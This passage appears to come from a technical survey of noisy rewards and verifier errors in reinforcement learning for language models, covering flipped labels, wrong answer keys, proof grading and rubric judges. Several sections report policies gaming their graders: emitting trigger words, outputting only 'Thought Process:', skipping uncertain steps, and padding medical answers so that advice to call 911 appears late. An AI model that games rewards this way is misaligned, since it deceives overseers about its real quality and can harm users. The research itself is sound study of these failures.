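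Rewarding a judge's reasons as well as its verdict seems to help. When Wang and colleagues trained a judge on verdicts alone, its agreement with human reasons declined. Multiplying the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons raised agreement from 25% to 37%, and accuracy rose by 3 and 7 points on two tests of reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also reports better judges after adding a bonus for a sound critique to the reward for a right verdict. Neither design rewards good reasons that come with a wrong verdict. This matters little, because wrong verdicts nearly always came with flawed critiques, so such cases seem to be rare among judges.

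A model can reach a correct verdict through sound reasoning even if its verdict changes with the order of the options. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to tell a machine learning research design from a version with a planted flaw. Sometimes a model was right in one order and wrong in the other. Claude Opus 4.7, given a description of each flaw, read the reasoning behind the right verdicts in these cases. In almost all of them the model had found the relevant part of the flawed design, and in most it had understood the flaw. A planted flaw, like an error in a proof, gives a judge something definite to find. People can prefer one chatbot answer to another for many reasons, so lucky verdicts are probably more common in general preference data than in proof checking.

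## Whether label errors average out in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new solutions at every step, so each kind of solution receives many labels over a training run. Random labeling errors are outweighed by the correct labels and mostly just slow training. More samples don't help, though, if the same kind of solution gets the same wrong label every time.

### How much signal survives random errors

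Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejects a right one with probability $b$, whatever else the response contains. Right answers then earn an average reward of $1-b$, and wrong answers earn $a$. The difference is

$$J=(1-b)-a=1-a-b,$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that tosses a coin. With $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong answers 0.3, so $J$ is 0.6. In a group of 16 rollouts, eight right and eight wrong, the right answers would earn less in total than the wrong ones in only about one group in a thousand.

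*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of GRPO with noisy rewards, finds that the policy improves if $J$ is positive and gets worse if it is negative. The size of $J$ affects how fast the policy changes.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates this, as it does the correction formulas. The average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers becomes $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The table applies this formula to the same verifier.

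| Share of attempts that are right | Gap with correct labels | Gap with errors | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.25 | 38% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.22 | 61% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.64 | 49% |

The loss is greatest on hard problems, because most attempts there are wrong and the verifier accepts 30% of them. Swapping the values of $a$ and $b$ would leave $J$ unchanged but switch the losses in the first and last rows. False positives should therefore do more harm than false negatives to a policy that fails most of its problems. *Rate or Fate?* reports a code generation experiment that fits this. The model scored 20.8 when trained with correct rewards. At $J=0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

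GRPO also clips its updates, which limits how far one batch can move the probability of a token. Let $\rho$ be the token's new probability divided by its old one. With typical limits, a positive advantage produces no gradient once $\rho$ exceeds 1.28, and a negative one produces none once $\rho$ falls below 0.8. At $\rho=1.4$, an advantage of +1 contributes 1.28 to the training objective, but an advantage of −1 contributes −1.4. If half the labels flip, these contributions don't cancel as they would without clipping, and the net update pulls the token back towards its old probability. So with clipping, the average update isn't $J$ times the clean one.

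Label errors that slow learning can also change the final policy. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Gupta and Joshi, whose October 2026 survey covers 58 studies of verifier errors, point out that the policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that a smaller $J$ moves this balance closer to the starting point. This may explain part of the losses of up to 30.7 points that El Mansouri and colleagues found with random flips, since they trained with this penalty and for a fixed number of passes.

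### Flipping rewards on purpose

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much the effect of errors depends on which ones occur together. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and the reward was the share of tests passed. For each problem, the test results of 16 rollouts form a grid. At a flip rate of 10%, they flipped either the whole grid, one test's results for all rollouts, all of one rollout's results, or single cells.

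| What flips together | Runs | Final score on correct tests |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 4 | 0.884 |
| The whole grid | 6 | 0.883 |
| One test, all rollouts | 2 | 0.881 |
| All tests, one rollout | 2 | 0.863 |
| A single cell | 2 | 0.852 |

All four kinds of noise have the same $J$ of 0.8, but flips that differ between rollouts seem to do more damage. Most rows have only two runs, so the differences are uncertain, but the formulas predict something similar. Flipping the whole grid reverses every advantage without changing its size, so on average 80% of the clean signal remains. Flipping rollouts separately distorts the comparisons within a group. For a right-or-wrong reward and a policy that is right 90% of the time, only 62% of the advantage gap between correct and incorrect rollouts remains, because half of the rollouts with a reward of 0 are correct.

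At higher rates, Plesner and colleagues flipped only whole grids. The score, averaged over two late checkpoints, was 0.890 with no flips, 0.870 with 30% flipped, 0.806 with 40% and 0.355 with 50%. The 95% interval for the change at 30% runs from a small gain to a loss of 4.2 points, so "within about 2 points" describes these runs, but the true loss could be larger.

The design also favours averaging, because the flips were redrawn each time the policy was trained on a problem. By the late checkpoints it had been trained on each problem about 33 times. At a flip rate of 30%, fewer than one problem in 100 would have had the wrong reward on most of those occasions. A mistake in an answer key, by contrast, gives the same wrong reward all 33 times.

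In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for whole questions and found even greater tolerance. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. With 50% flipped, which makes $J$ zero, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

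Scores on MATH-500 may also exaggerate how well Qwen models tolerate bad labels. In another study in the survey, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, and the gains didn't carry over to Llama. One possible reason is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

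### Wrong answers that the model already favours

A wrong answer in an answer key is usually one a solver might plausibly reach, unlike a random flip. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) imitated such mistakes. For some of their 2,048 training problems, they sampled 96 responses from the model and replaced the correct answer with the model's most frequent wrong one.

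Most models performed about as well on the test problems with up to 30% of answers replaced as they did with a correct answer key. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% replaced. Llama models in the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, did noticeably worse when 50% or more were replaced.

This doesn't contradict the finding that 50% flips stop learning. Flipping a question's rewards gives every wrong answer a reward of 1, whereas a wrong key rewards only the wrong answer that matches it. Suppose 30% of the model's wrong answers to a question match its wrong key. Right answers then earn 0 and wrong ones earn 0.3 on average, so $J$ is −0.3, compared with −1 under flipping. If 70% of questions have wrong keys, the average $J$ over all questions is $0.3\times1-0.7\times0.3=0.09$, still positive.

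Label errors can average out across questions only if the model learns something that applies to more than one question. A model that memorizes the answer to each question will also memorize the wrong answers. Rahman and colleagues found signs of memorization in Llama, whose training reward on mathematics rose almost equally fast no matter how many answers they replaced. In a separate experiment with only eight training problems, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did.

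Extra training before reinforcement learning also made Llama more tolerant of label errors. After the 3-billion-parameter base model was trained further on mathematical text and then fine-tuned on worked solutions with explicit reasoning, it improved under reinforcement learning with 70% of the answers replaced, while the standard instruction-tuned Llama didn't.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about the same kind of error. They started with a dataset whose labels were all supposed to be wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Earlier work had found that training on it lowered accuracy by less than 5%. When they checked 20 of the labels by hand, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers were in a form the checker didn't recognise. They used GPT-5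 Pro to list the valid answers, compared each label with the list, and removed 16.4% of the data.

After training on the remaining 12,769 wrong answers, the same Qwen model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct ones, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting something in a box. Averaged over five benchmarks, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong answers solved fewer problems than it had before training.

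Losses of a point or two at low error rates would be hard to see in training curves, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. The contamination could also affect Rahman and colleagues' results. For each replacement, they chose the most frequent answer that their checker rejected, which could well be a correct answer in an unusual form. If some of the replacements were correct, the models tolerated an error rate below 70%.

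Statistical correction didn't help. Zhu and Kang tried five modified training methods with half the answers wrong, including one that corrects rewards for known error rates. All performed about as well as plain GRPO and more than 3 points worse on MATH-500 than GRPO with correct answers. Gupta and Joshi found that the correction failed even with the true error rates. As in preference learning, a single error rate gives the share of labels that are wrong without identifying which ones.

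Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found human annotation errors in 372. Five models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

In the experiments so far, the developer set the share of wrong labels. A policy can also change the error rate by writing more of whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call errors systematic if they depend on the question and the output, and random if they depend only on whether the answer is right. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could check every reward, and built specific faults into the verifier.

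Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the policy stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as a policy trained with a correct verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers in English, the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

False positives did lasting harm. One verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct number. By about step 50, the policy had learned to produce such answers. The verifier was then accepting nearly all of the policy's wrong answers, so $a$ had risen to almost 1 and $J$ had fallen to almost 0. Nearly every rollout earned the same reward, so the policy had little left to learn from, and its accuracy stopped rising well below the level reached with correct rewards.

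Other verifiers accepted any output that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model started with it and then mostly solved the problem properly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like code and gave an arbitrary number as the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

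The initial error rate didn't predict these results, and the collapse could begin with very few false positives. According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss of accuracy depended on how often the policy used the trigger word before training, multiplied by how much more reward outputs with the word earned. If the policy gets a sum right 30% of the time, outputs without the word earn 0.3 on average, while outputs with it always earn 1, so training moves the policy towards using the word. When the verifier accepted the word only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it.

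Real verifiers can fail in the same way. In one study from the survey, a language model used as a judge tended to accept responses that began like reasoning, and after training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". But systematic false positives don't always grow. Unit tests that accepted some incorrect programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points without changing accuracy on separate tests, and the amount of false reward didn't increase over 800 steps. Presumably the policy had no single trick that would pass many different tests.

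### Where partly correct solutions fit

If labels are meant to reward sound reasoning, checking the final answer gives noisy labels. $J$ is then the probability that sound reasoning reaches the right answer minus the probability that unsound reasoning does. Wen and colleagues use this difference to argue that outcome labels favour sound reasoning on average.

But these errors aren't random. The digit-cancelling in the flawed positive D gets a 1 every time the policy tries it on 16/64, so more rollouts don't average the error out. The policy can also repeat the trick, as it could with "python", but unlike "python", a flawed method earns the reward only when it produces the right answer, which digit-cancelling rarely does on other fractions. Recalling a memorized answer or guessing on a multiple-choice question works much more widely, so it is closer to an error that a policy can exploit.

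Near misses are less worrying in this respect. If the standard gives credit for B's valid steps, B's label of 0 is a systematic false negative. The policy can still avoid that label by getting the last line right, except on problems where no rollout does.

The most direct evidence on flawed positives comes from *FAPO*. Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-32B check the reasoning in three models' solutions with correct answers, and it found flaws in 20 to 40% of them, as mentioned earlier. On a test set with human labels, 85% of the flaws it reported were real, and it missed 9% of the real ones, so false alarms and misses should roughly cancel in the total.

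They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on outcome labels and tracked what share of its correct rollouts had flawed reasoning. The model got more problems right, but the flawed share stayed at around 30%. At a constant 30%, a rise in accuracy from 20% to 60% would increase flawed positives from 6% of all rollouts to 18%. If the label errors had been random with a positive $J$, unsound reasoning should have become rarer as training went on.

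In a preliminary trial, Ding and colleagues gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first than with outcome labels, but ended up higher. They conclude that flawed positives help early in training, when the model can rarely solve a problem properly, and do harm later by competing with sound solutions. In Shang and colleagues' analysis, too, credit for imperfect solutions can either help a policy or trap it.

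*FAPO* gives a reward of +1 for a sound solution, 0 for a flawed positive and −1 for a wrong answer, which is meant to keep the early benefit. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which is the share of sound solutions minus the share of wrong answers. A flawed positive therefore gets a positive advantage while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and a negative one once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. The table shows this for two groups of eight rollouts.

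| Group | Reward | Advantage if sound | Advantage if flawed | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | Outcome label | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| | *FAPO* | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | Outcome label | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| | *FAPO* | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

For the four solutions to 16/64 + 1/3, the sound solution A would get +1.51, D would get +0.30, and B and C would get −0.90 each. The reward separates A from D but gives the near miss no partial credit.

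Running a 32-billion-parameter judge on every rollout would be too slow, so Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the flaws, using labels from Qwen3-32B. The closer the model's predicted error position was to the first error, the more reward it received, which was meant to stop it from guessing "flawed" without finding an error. Its F1 score for detecting flawed positives rose from 81.2 to 89.4, slightly above Qwen3-32B's 87.8. Using the smaller model added less than 20% to the training time.

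They compared outcome labels with the *FAPO* reward on Qwen2.5-32B. GPQA-Diamond, the last test in the table, consists of multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | Accuracy (%), outcome labels | Accuracy (%), *FAPO* | Flawed share of right answers (%), outcome labels | Flawed share (%), *FAPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 42.4 | 15.5 | 7.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5 | 33.5 | 10.9 | 1.7 |
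| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0 | 53.1 | 45.7 | 42.0 |

When only right answers with sound reasoning are counted, the gains on the two AIME sets are about 6.5 points each. The improvement in reasoning is less certain than the improvement in answers, because the reasoning was judged by Qwen3-32B, whose labels had also trained the detector. Humans checked 20 right answers per test and model, and the number with flawed reasoning fell from 4 to 2, from 1 to 0, and from 10 to 7. These checks also suggest that reasoning improved, but they cover very few solutions. Flaws remained common on GPQA-Diamond, where a guess among the four options is right a quarter of the time.

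It is still unclear how harshly to treat flawed positives. With the 7-billion-parameter model, giving them a reward of +1, as outcome labels do, led to a score of 32.1. A reward of 1/3 gave 34.6, 0 gave 36.8, and −1/3 gave 39.6. (The paper prints 1/3 and −1/3 as the size of the penalty, but by its formula they are the rewards.) Each lower reward gave a higher score, so the default reward of 0 seems too high for the early benefit that flawed positives provide.

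The detector also has to be accurate. When Ding and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter model without its special training, the policy improved less. That version caught 98% of flawed positives, but about 30% of the solutions it flagged were sound. These false alarms also depend on a solution's content, so a policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers them.

Ding and colleagues tried a finer reward, scoring each solution by the proportion of its steps that came before the first error. Accuracy improved at first and then stalled, because the policy had learned a new way to exploit the reward, which was to write down only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest. It began to jump to conclusions, one of the faults the reward was supposed to remove.

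## Whether graded labels are more reliable than binary ones

Two examiners who mark a proof out of 7 will give the same label less often than two who only pass or fail it, because they have more labels to choose from. This lower agreement doesn't make the marks worse training data. Preference training and GRPO compare solutions with each other, and marks that are often off by a point can still rank solutions better than pass/fail labels on which examiners mostly agree.

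Suppose an examiner is equally likely to give a solution the mark it deserves, one point more or one point less, with marks capped at 7. Two such examiners give B, a near miss that deserves 6, the same mark 33% of the time. If they instead pass any solution they would give at least 6 points, they agree about B 56% of the time. But a single examiner's marks rank the solutions correctly more often than pass/fail verdicts do.

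| Pair | Label | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (6 points) and a 4-point solution | Mark | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| | Pass or fail | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| A (7 points) and B (6 points) | Mark | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| | Pass or fail | 33% | 67% | 0% |

In this example, only the marks ever reverse the order of a pair. Larger marking errors would cause more reversals, so the case for grades depends on how large those errors are in practice.

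### Marks for competition proofs

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) introduces ProofBench, a dataset of 435 proofs. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof for each of 145 problems. The problems come from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam.

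Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of these schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. An expert then marked each proof from 0 to 7, using the scheme as a guide rather than a checklist, so that a valid proof by another route could still earn full marks. For 41% of the proofs, more than one expert gave a mark, and the marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. When the marks differed by more than that, the experts discussed the proof until they agreed.

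This is good agreement, but "within one point" counts a 6 and a 7 as the same, and that point is the difference between B and A. The experts also worked together in meeting rooms and could consult an AI's written judgment, so their marks may not have been fully independent. Human verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" have errors too. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimated accuracy of 90.4% for such verdicts in another collection of proofs. Neither study had the same people label the same proofs both ways, so the two percentages don't show which kind of label people give more reliably.

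Ma and colleagues then asked six language models to mark the proofs, with and without the marking scheme and the reference solution. For four of the models, the table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance in points between the model's mark and the experts'.

| Grader | Scheme and reference | Scheme only | Reference only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
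| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |

Most of the improvement comes from the marking scheme. Given the scheme, three of these four graders did slightly better without the reference solution than with it, which is consistent with what Qu and colleagues found when they chose a grader for QED-Nano.

Without the scheme or the reference, the graders were too generous to bad proofs. On proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points, o3 gave 1.7 points too many on average. On good proofs, it gave about 0.8 points fewer than it did with both documents. One Putnam proof relied on an inequality that fails for some values. With the documents, o3 found the flaw and gave the proof 1 point, but without them it called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7.

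Kendall's tau measures how well the graders ordered the proofs, where 1 means the same order as the experts and 0 means no relation. Removing both documents raised o3's average error by about three quarters but only lowered its tau from 0.50 to 0.44. Much of the scheme's benefit for o3 was therefore in setting how generously it graded, and a grader that is equally generous to every solution does no harm in GRPO. DeepSeek-R1's tau fell much further, from 0.43 to 0.10, so the documents also helped it order the proofs. These values are rough because there were only three proofs per problem.

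Replacing the marking scheme had a similar effect. When Gemini wrote a new scheme from the same instructions, o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. Its error with no scheme was 1.33, so about half of the original scheme's benefit came from sharing the experts' own allocation of points. Tau rose slightly, from 0.50 with the original scheme to 0.52 with Gemini's, but fell to 0.46 with a scheme written by o3.

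The best grader, which Ma and colleagues call ProofGrader, has o3 mark each proof five times with both documents and takes the median. Its mean absolute error is 0.926, and 77.7% of its marks are within a point of the experts'. The mean absolute error for a single run was 0.981, so taking the median of five runs reduced the error by only about 6%. Most of the error must be the same in every run, so more runs won't average it out.

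Some of these repeated errors look easy for a policy to exploit. ProofGrader gave too many points to proofs that followed the layout of the marking scheme even when their central claim was false, and it often treated a fatal gap as a missing detail. It also marked some good proofs too low because they began with a failed attempt the solver later abandoned. Graders can also give inflated scores to proofs from their own family of models. Gemini marked its own proofs 1.4 points too high on average, though o3 marked its own slightly too low.

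### Choosing the best of sixteen proofs

To test whether marks are useful for choosing among proofs, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025. Human experts marked all 464 proofs. Each automatic grader then picked the proof it rated highest for each problem, and its score was the average human mark of its picks.

| Selector | Average human mark of the chosen proof |
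|---|---|
| Binary grader | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Human oracle, which always picks the best | 4.62 |

ProofGrader closes 78% of the gap between the binary grader and the oracle. Ma and colleagues attribute the binary grader's poor result to ties. When it accepts several proofs, it cannot rank a 7-point proof above a 5-point one.

The binary grader is a weak baseline, though. ProofBench also contains 29 problems from 2025, and o3's single proofs of them averaged about 2.8 points. The comparison is rough, because the proofs and some of the markers were different, but it suggests that the binary grader chose little better than at random. This measure also put it at a disadvantage, because only 14 of the 29 problems had any proof worth 6 points or more. On the rest, even a perfect pass-or-fail grader would have rejected all 16 proofs and had to guess.

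ProofGrader also has advantages over the binary grader besides its extra levels. It reads a marking scheme and a reference solution, and it marks each proof five times, while Ma and colleagues describe the binary grader as naive. Comparing both with a grader that gives marks from 0 to 7, but reads neither document and marks each proof once, would show how much of the 1.66-point gap comes from the extra levels and how much from the documents and repeated marking.

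Ma and colleagues ran this grader but show its result only as a curve on a chart. They describe it as significantly worse than the graders with a marking scheme, and the binary graders as much worse than the graded ones. So the levels probably help, and the marking scheme certainly accounts for a good part of the gap.

### A second test of the same proofs

Mahdavi and colleagues repeated the selection test on these 29 problems and on 60 others with eight proofs each, using the open models GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B as graders. Marks out of 7 had no consistent advantage over binary verdicts. They did better only when results were measured by the average mark of the chosen proofs, and the researchers interpret this as evidence that marks out of 7 are better for finding the best incorrect proof.

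The results probably differ because this time each grader judged every proof 32 times and the team averaged the verdicts, so the final scores were no longer binary. In the example at the start of this section, A would pass all 32 times and B about 21 times, so the averages would almost always separate them. But a 4-point solution and the hopeless attempt C would both pass zero times. Repeated verdicts can thus recover differences near the pass mark, but only graded marks can rank solutions far below it. Averaging also requires the verdicts to vary independently, and ProofGrader's repeated errors show that they may not.

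In the selection test, a marking scheme or reference proof didn't help these graders, and Qwen3-235B did worse with both. When the graders judged proofs one at a time, the effect depended on the grader and the proofs. On ProofBench, with 6 points as the pass mark, a scheme raised the F1 score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 55 to 71, but GPT-OSS-120B's only from 76 to 80. On a separate set of 204 proofs from three 2025 competitions, a scheme made almost no difference to either model. All these results come from few problems. The selection test used 29, so a single problem changes a grader's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points.

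Binary verdicts depended heavily on the prompt's wording. A strict prompt told GPT-OSS-120B to accept a proof only if every step was rigorously justified, and a lenient one told it to accept any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. On ProofBench, the model accepted 26% of the good proofs under the strict prompt, and 95% of the proofs it accepted were good. Under the lenient prompt it accepted 79% of the good proofs, but only 74% of those it accepted were good. The problem of differing pass marks therefore also arises within a single model. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a stricter prompt, its average mark fell by only 0.3 points and its tau from 0.50 to 0.46. A change in strictness that moves every mark by a fraction of a point can change the verdict on many proofs close to the pass mark.

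GPT-OSS-120B became stricter in much the same way when it judged each step separately and passed a proof only if every step was right. Its precision rose from 74% to 89%, but its recall fell from 79% to 36%.

False acceptances matter most where correct proofs are rare. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 attempts at two hard olympiad problems, and it accepted seven, all with critical errors. Giving it the reference solution or taking a majority of five verdicts didn't fix this. A policy trained on those verdicts would get rewards only for flawed proofs. Marks might reduce the harm if the grader gave the seven proofs only 4 or 5 points, but it may not always do so, since ProofGrader tends to reward well-organized false arguments. All these graders date from 2025, and newer models presumably make fewer such mistakes.

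### Ratings, comparisons and longer scales

Most other tests of graded labels use general assistant answers, where people disagree more. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate each answer in a pair on a five-level scale, then say which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The annotators could not call a valid pair equal.

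The raw comparisons in Wang and colleagues' data agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. This measure counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It rose to 0.84 after they kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those were far apart. Dropping pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.88. Some of this rise is automatic, since discarding judgments that disagree leaves those that agree. The cleaning also removes the close calls, where a graded label should be most useful.

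Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of label, with the data matched in this way. The label format made little difference to the models' performance on RewardBench.

| Training labels | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, strength ignored | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
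| Ratings first, then comparisons with loss multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

Using the strength of a preference added 1.2 points, but only with a suitable loss. Using it as a margin, as in Llama 2, added nothing to the average. The last row suggests that ratings and comparisons contain different information, and the annotations support this. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A direct comparison can therefore reveal a difference that a five-level scale misses, even though it has only two outcomes.

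*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest result against a finer scale. Its reward model, called branch-and-rethink, reads two answers, picks a few aspects to examine, then rereads the answers with those in mind and names the better one. Jiao and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Another version, which had to predict a score from −3 to 3 for the strength of the preference, did worse on the benchmarks. They attribute this to the model focusing on the exact number instead of which answer was better.

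That is a fair warning about what to reward, but it is little evidence about the reliability of graded judgments. Jiao and colleagues say the scale maps binary labels onto the range from −3 to 3. If a label is originally binary, mapping it to a longer scale adds no information about the strength of the preference and gives the model a harder target. The three benchmarks also count only wins and losses, so the model could not score higher by predicting that an answer was much better rather than just better. The ordinal losses described earlier avoid part of the problem because they use the strength of a preference to train a score and don't require the model to generate a number.

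The length of a grading scale also matters. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items, including summaries, chatbot answers and moral choices, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale, with 0–100 in between.

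Agreement didn't fall steadily as the scale got longer, so the result doesn't support a rule that coarser scales are better. The number of available levels can't explain the result, because all the graders could use fractions and give 3.5 out of 5 instead of 7 out of 10. The scale's endpoints seem to change how people and models spread their scores.

Li and colleagues measured absolute agreement, which falls if one grader always scores a point higher, even when both graders put the items in the same order. As o3's marks showed, a grader can do badly on absolute agreement while the order of the items barely changes. The best scale also varied between tasks, and the study included neither a binary scale nor mathematical proofs. Its results give developers a reason to test a scale before training, but no reason to prefer 7 levels to 2.

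### When the policy trains against the judge

A rubric score is often a sum of many binary labels, one for each criterion. According to Gupta and Joshi, a weak judge in one set of experiments wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical questions and wrongly rejected 6.8% of met ones, measured against a panel of stronger models. On science questions, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%.

Random errors of this size would be tolerable. If one answer meets eight of ten equally weighted criteria and another meets six, then at the medical error rates the better answer would score higher 85% of the time, tie 12% of the time and score lower 4% of the time. Adding up criteria averages out some of the judge's mistakes, which a single verdict can't do. This benefit shrinks when the criteria are harder to judge. In another study from the survey, the 18 judges had balanced accuracies from 56% to 85%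 on difficult items that had caused disagreement, where guessing gives 50%.

The errors also change during training. The original study of the weak judge, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained policies against it and checked the results with the stronger panel. The policies' scores from the weak judge rose, but the gains didn't carry over to the panel's scores. On the medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%.

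The share of wrong credits can grow because the policy learns what fools the judge or because real improvements become scarce, so a high share doesn't by itself prove that the policy is exploiting the judge. Suppose the judge errs on 10% of criteria, and training fulfils ten of the 100 criteria an answer has yet to meet. The judge would correctly credit about nine of those ten and wrongly credit about nine of the other 90, so half of the new credits would be wrong even if its error rate stayed constant. Whatever the cause, an error rate measured before training is a poor guide to how accurate the rewards are late in training.

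*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that a stronger judge reduced the exploitation but didn't eliminate it, and the share of wrong credits showed no similar rise. Yet when other judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Training made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so the policy learned to include more. The study calibrated its panel of reference judges against human experts, but these judges are language models too and may share some blind spots with the judges they were checking.

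Adding up points can also rank a worse answer higher, even when every individual judgment is right and the judges agree. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models for medical consultations, where a model could miss the one decision that mattered and make up the points with unrequested advice. In one emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Rubric scores rose during training, but the answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's, as measured by physicians' criteria that weren't used in training.

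The cap on D's marks for 16/64 + 1/3 guards against the same fault. The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* goes further by grouping the criteria into dimensions and counting a dimension only if the answer meets all of its criteria and commits none of its listed failures. An answer that meets most but not all of the criteria in a dimension therefore gets no credit for them.

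## Whether partial credit leads to full solutions

A policy learns nothing from a binary reward when every rollout in a group fails. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in 85% of groups of 16, and reducing that to 5% by sampling alone would take about 300 rollouts per problem. Partial credit can provide a signal from the same 16 rollouts if some failures are better than others and the grader can distinguish them. It is less clear whether following that signal leads a policy to full solutions.

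A pass-or-fail reward can give a policy almost no signal. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about the heart, using a judge model that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They then rescored 6,000 answers from training. Only 21 (0.35%) would have earned a pass-or-fail reward, while 62.2% earned something under a graded one. An answer with 92% of the available points would have got nothing under pass-or-fail scoring. The policy wrote six answers per question, so at most 21 of the 1,000 groups would have given it any signal. But Ahmadi and colleagues didn't train a model on the binary reward, so these figures don't show that the graded signal was good.

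Training on Ahmadi and colleagues' two graded rewards raised accuracy on 500 heart questions from 36.2% to 50.2% with the first and 49.8% with the second. Two other rewards that also gave partial credit, a plain weighted sum of the criteria and a single overall score, led to 39.6% and 41.2%. The bonus for questions with many criteria, to which Ahmadi and colleagues partly attribute the difference, multiplies every reward in a group by the same factor, so GRPO cancels it when dividing by the standard deviation. Their second reward also did almost as well without the bonus. The models trained on the two better rewards took about 60% longer to answer than the others, probably because they wrote more, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

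### The share of tests that a program passes

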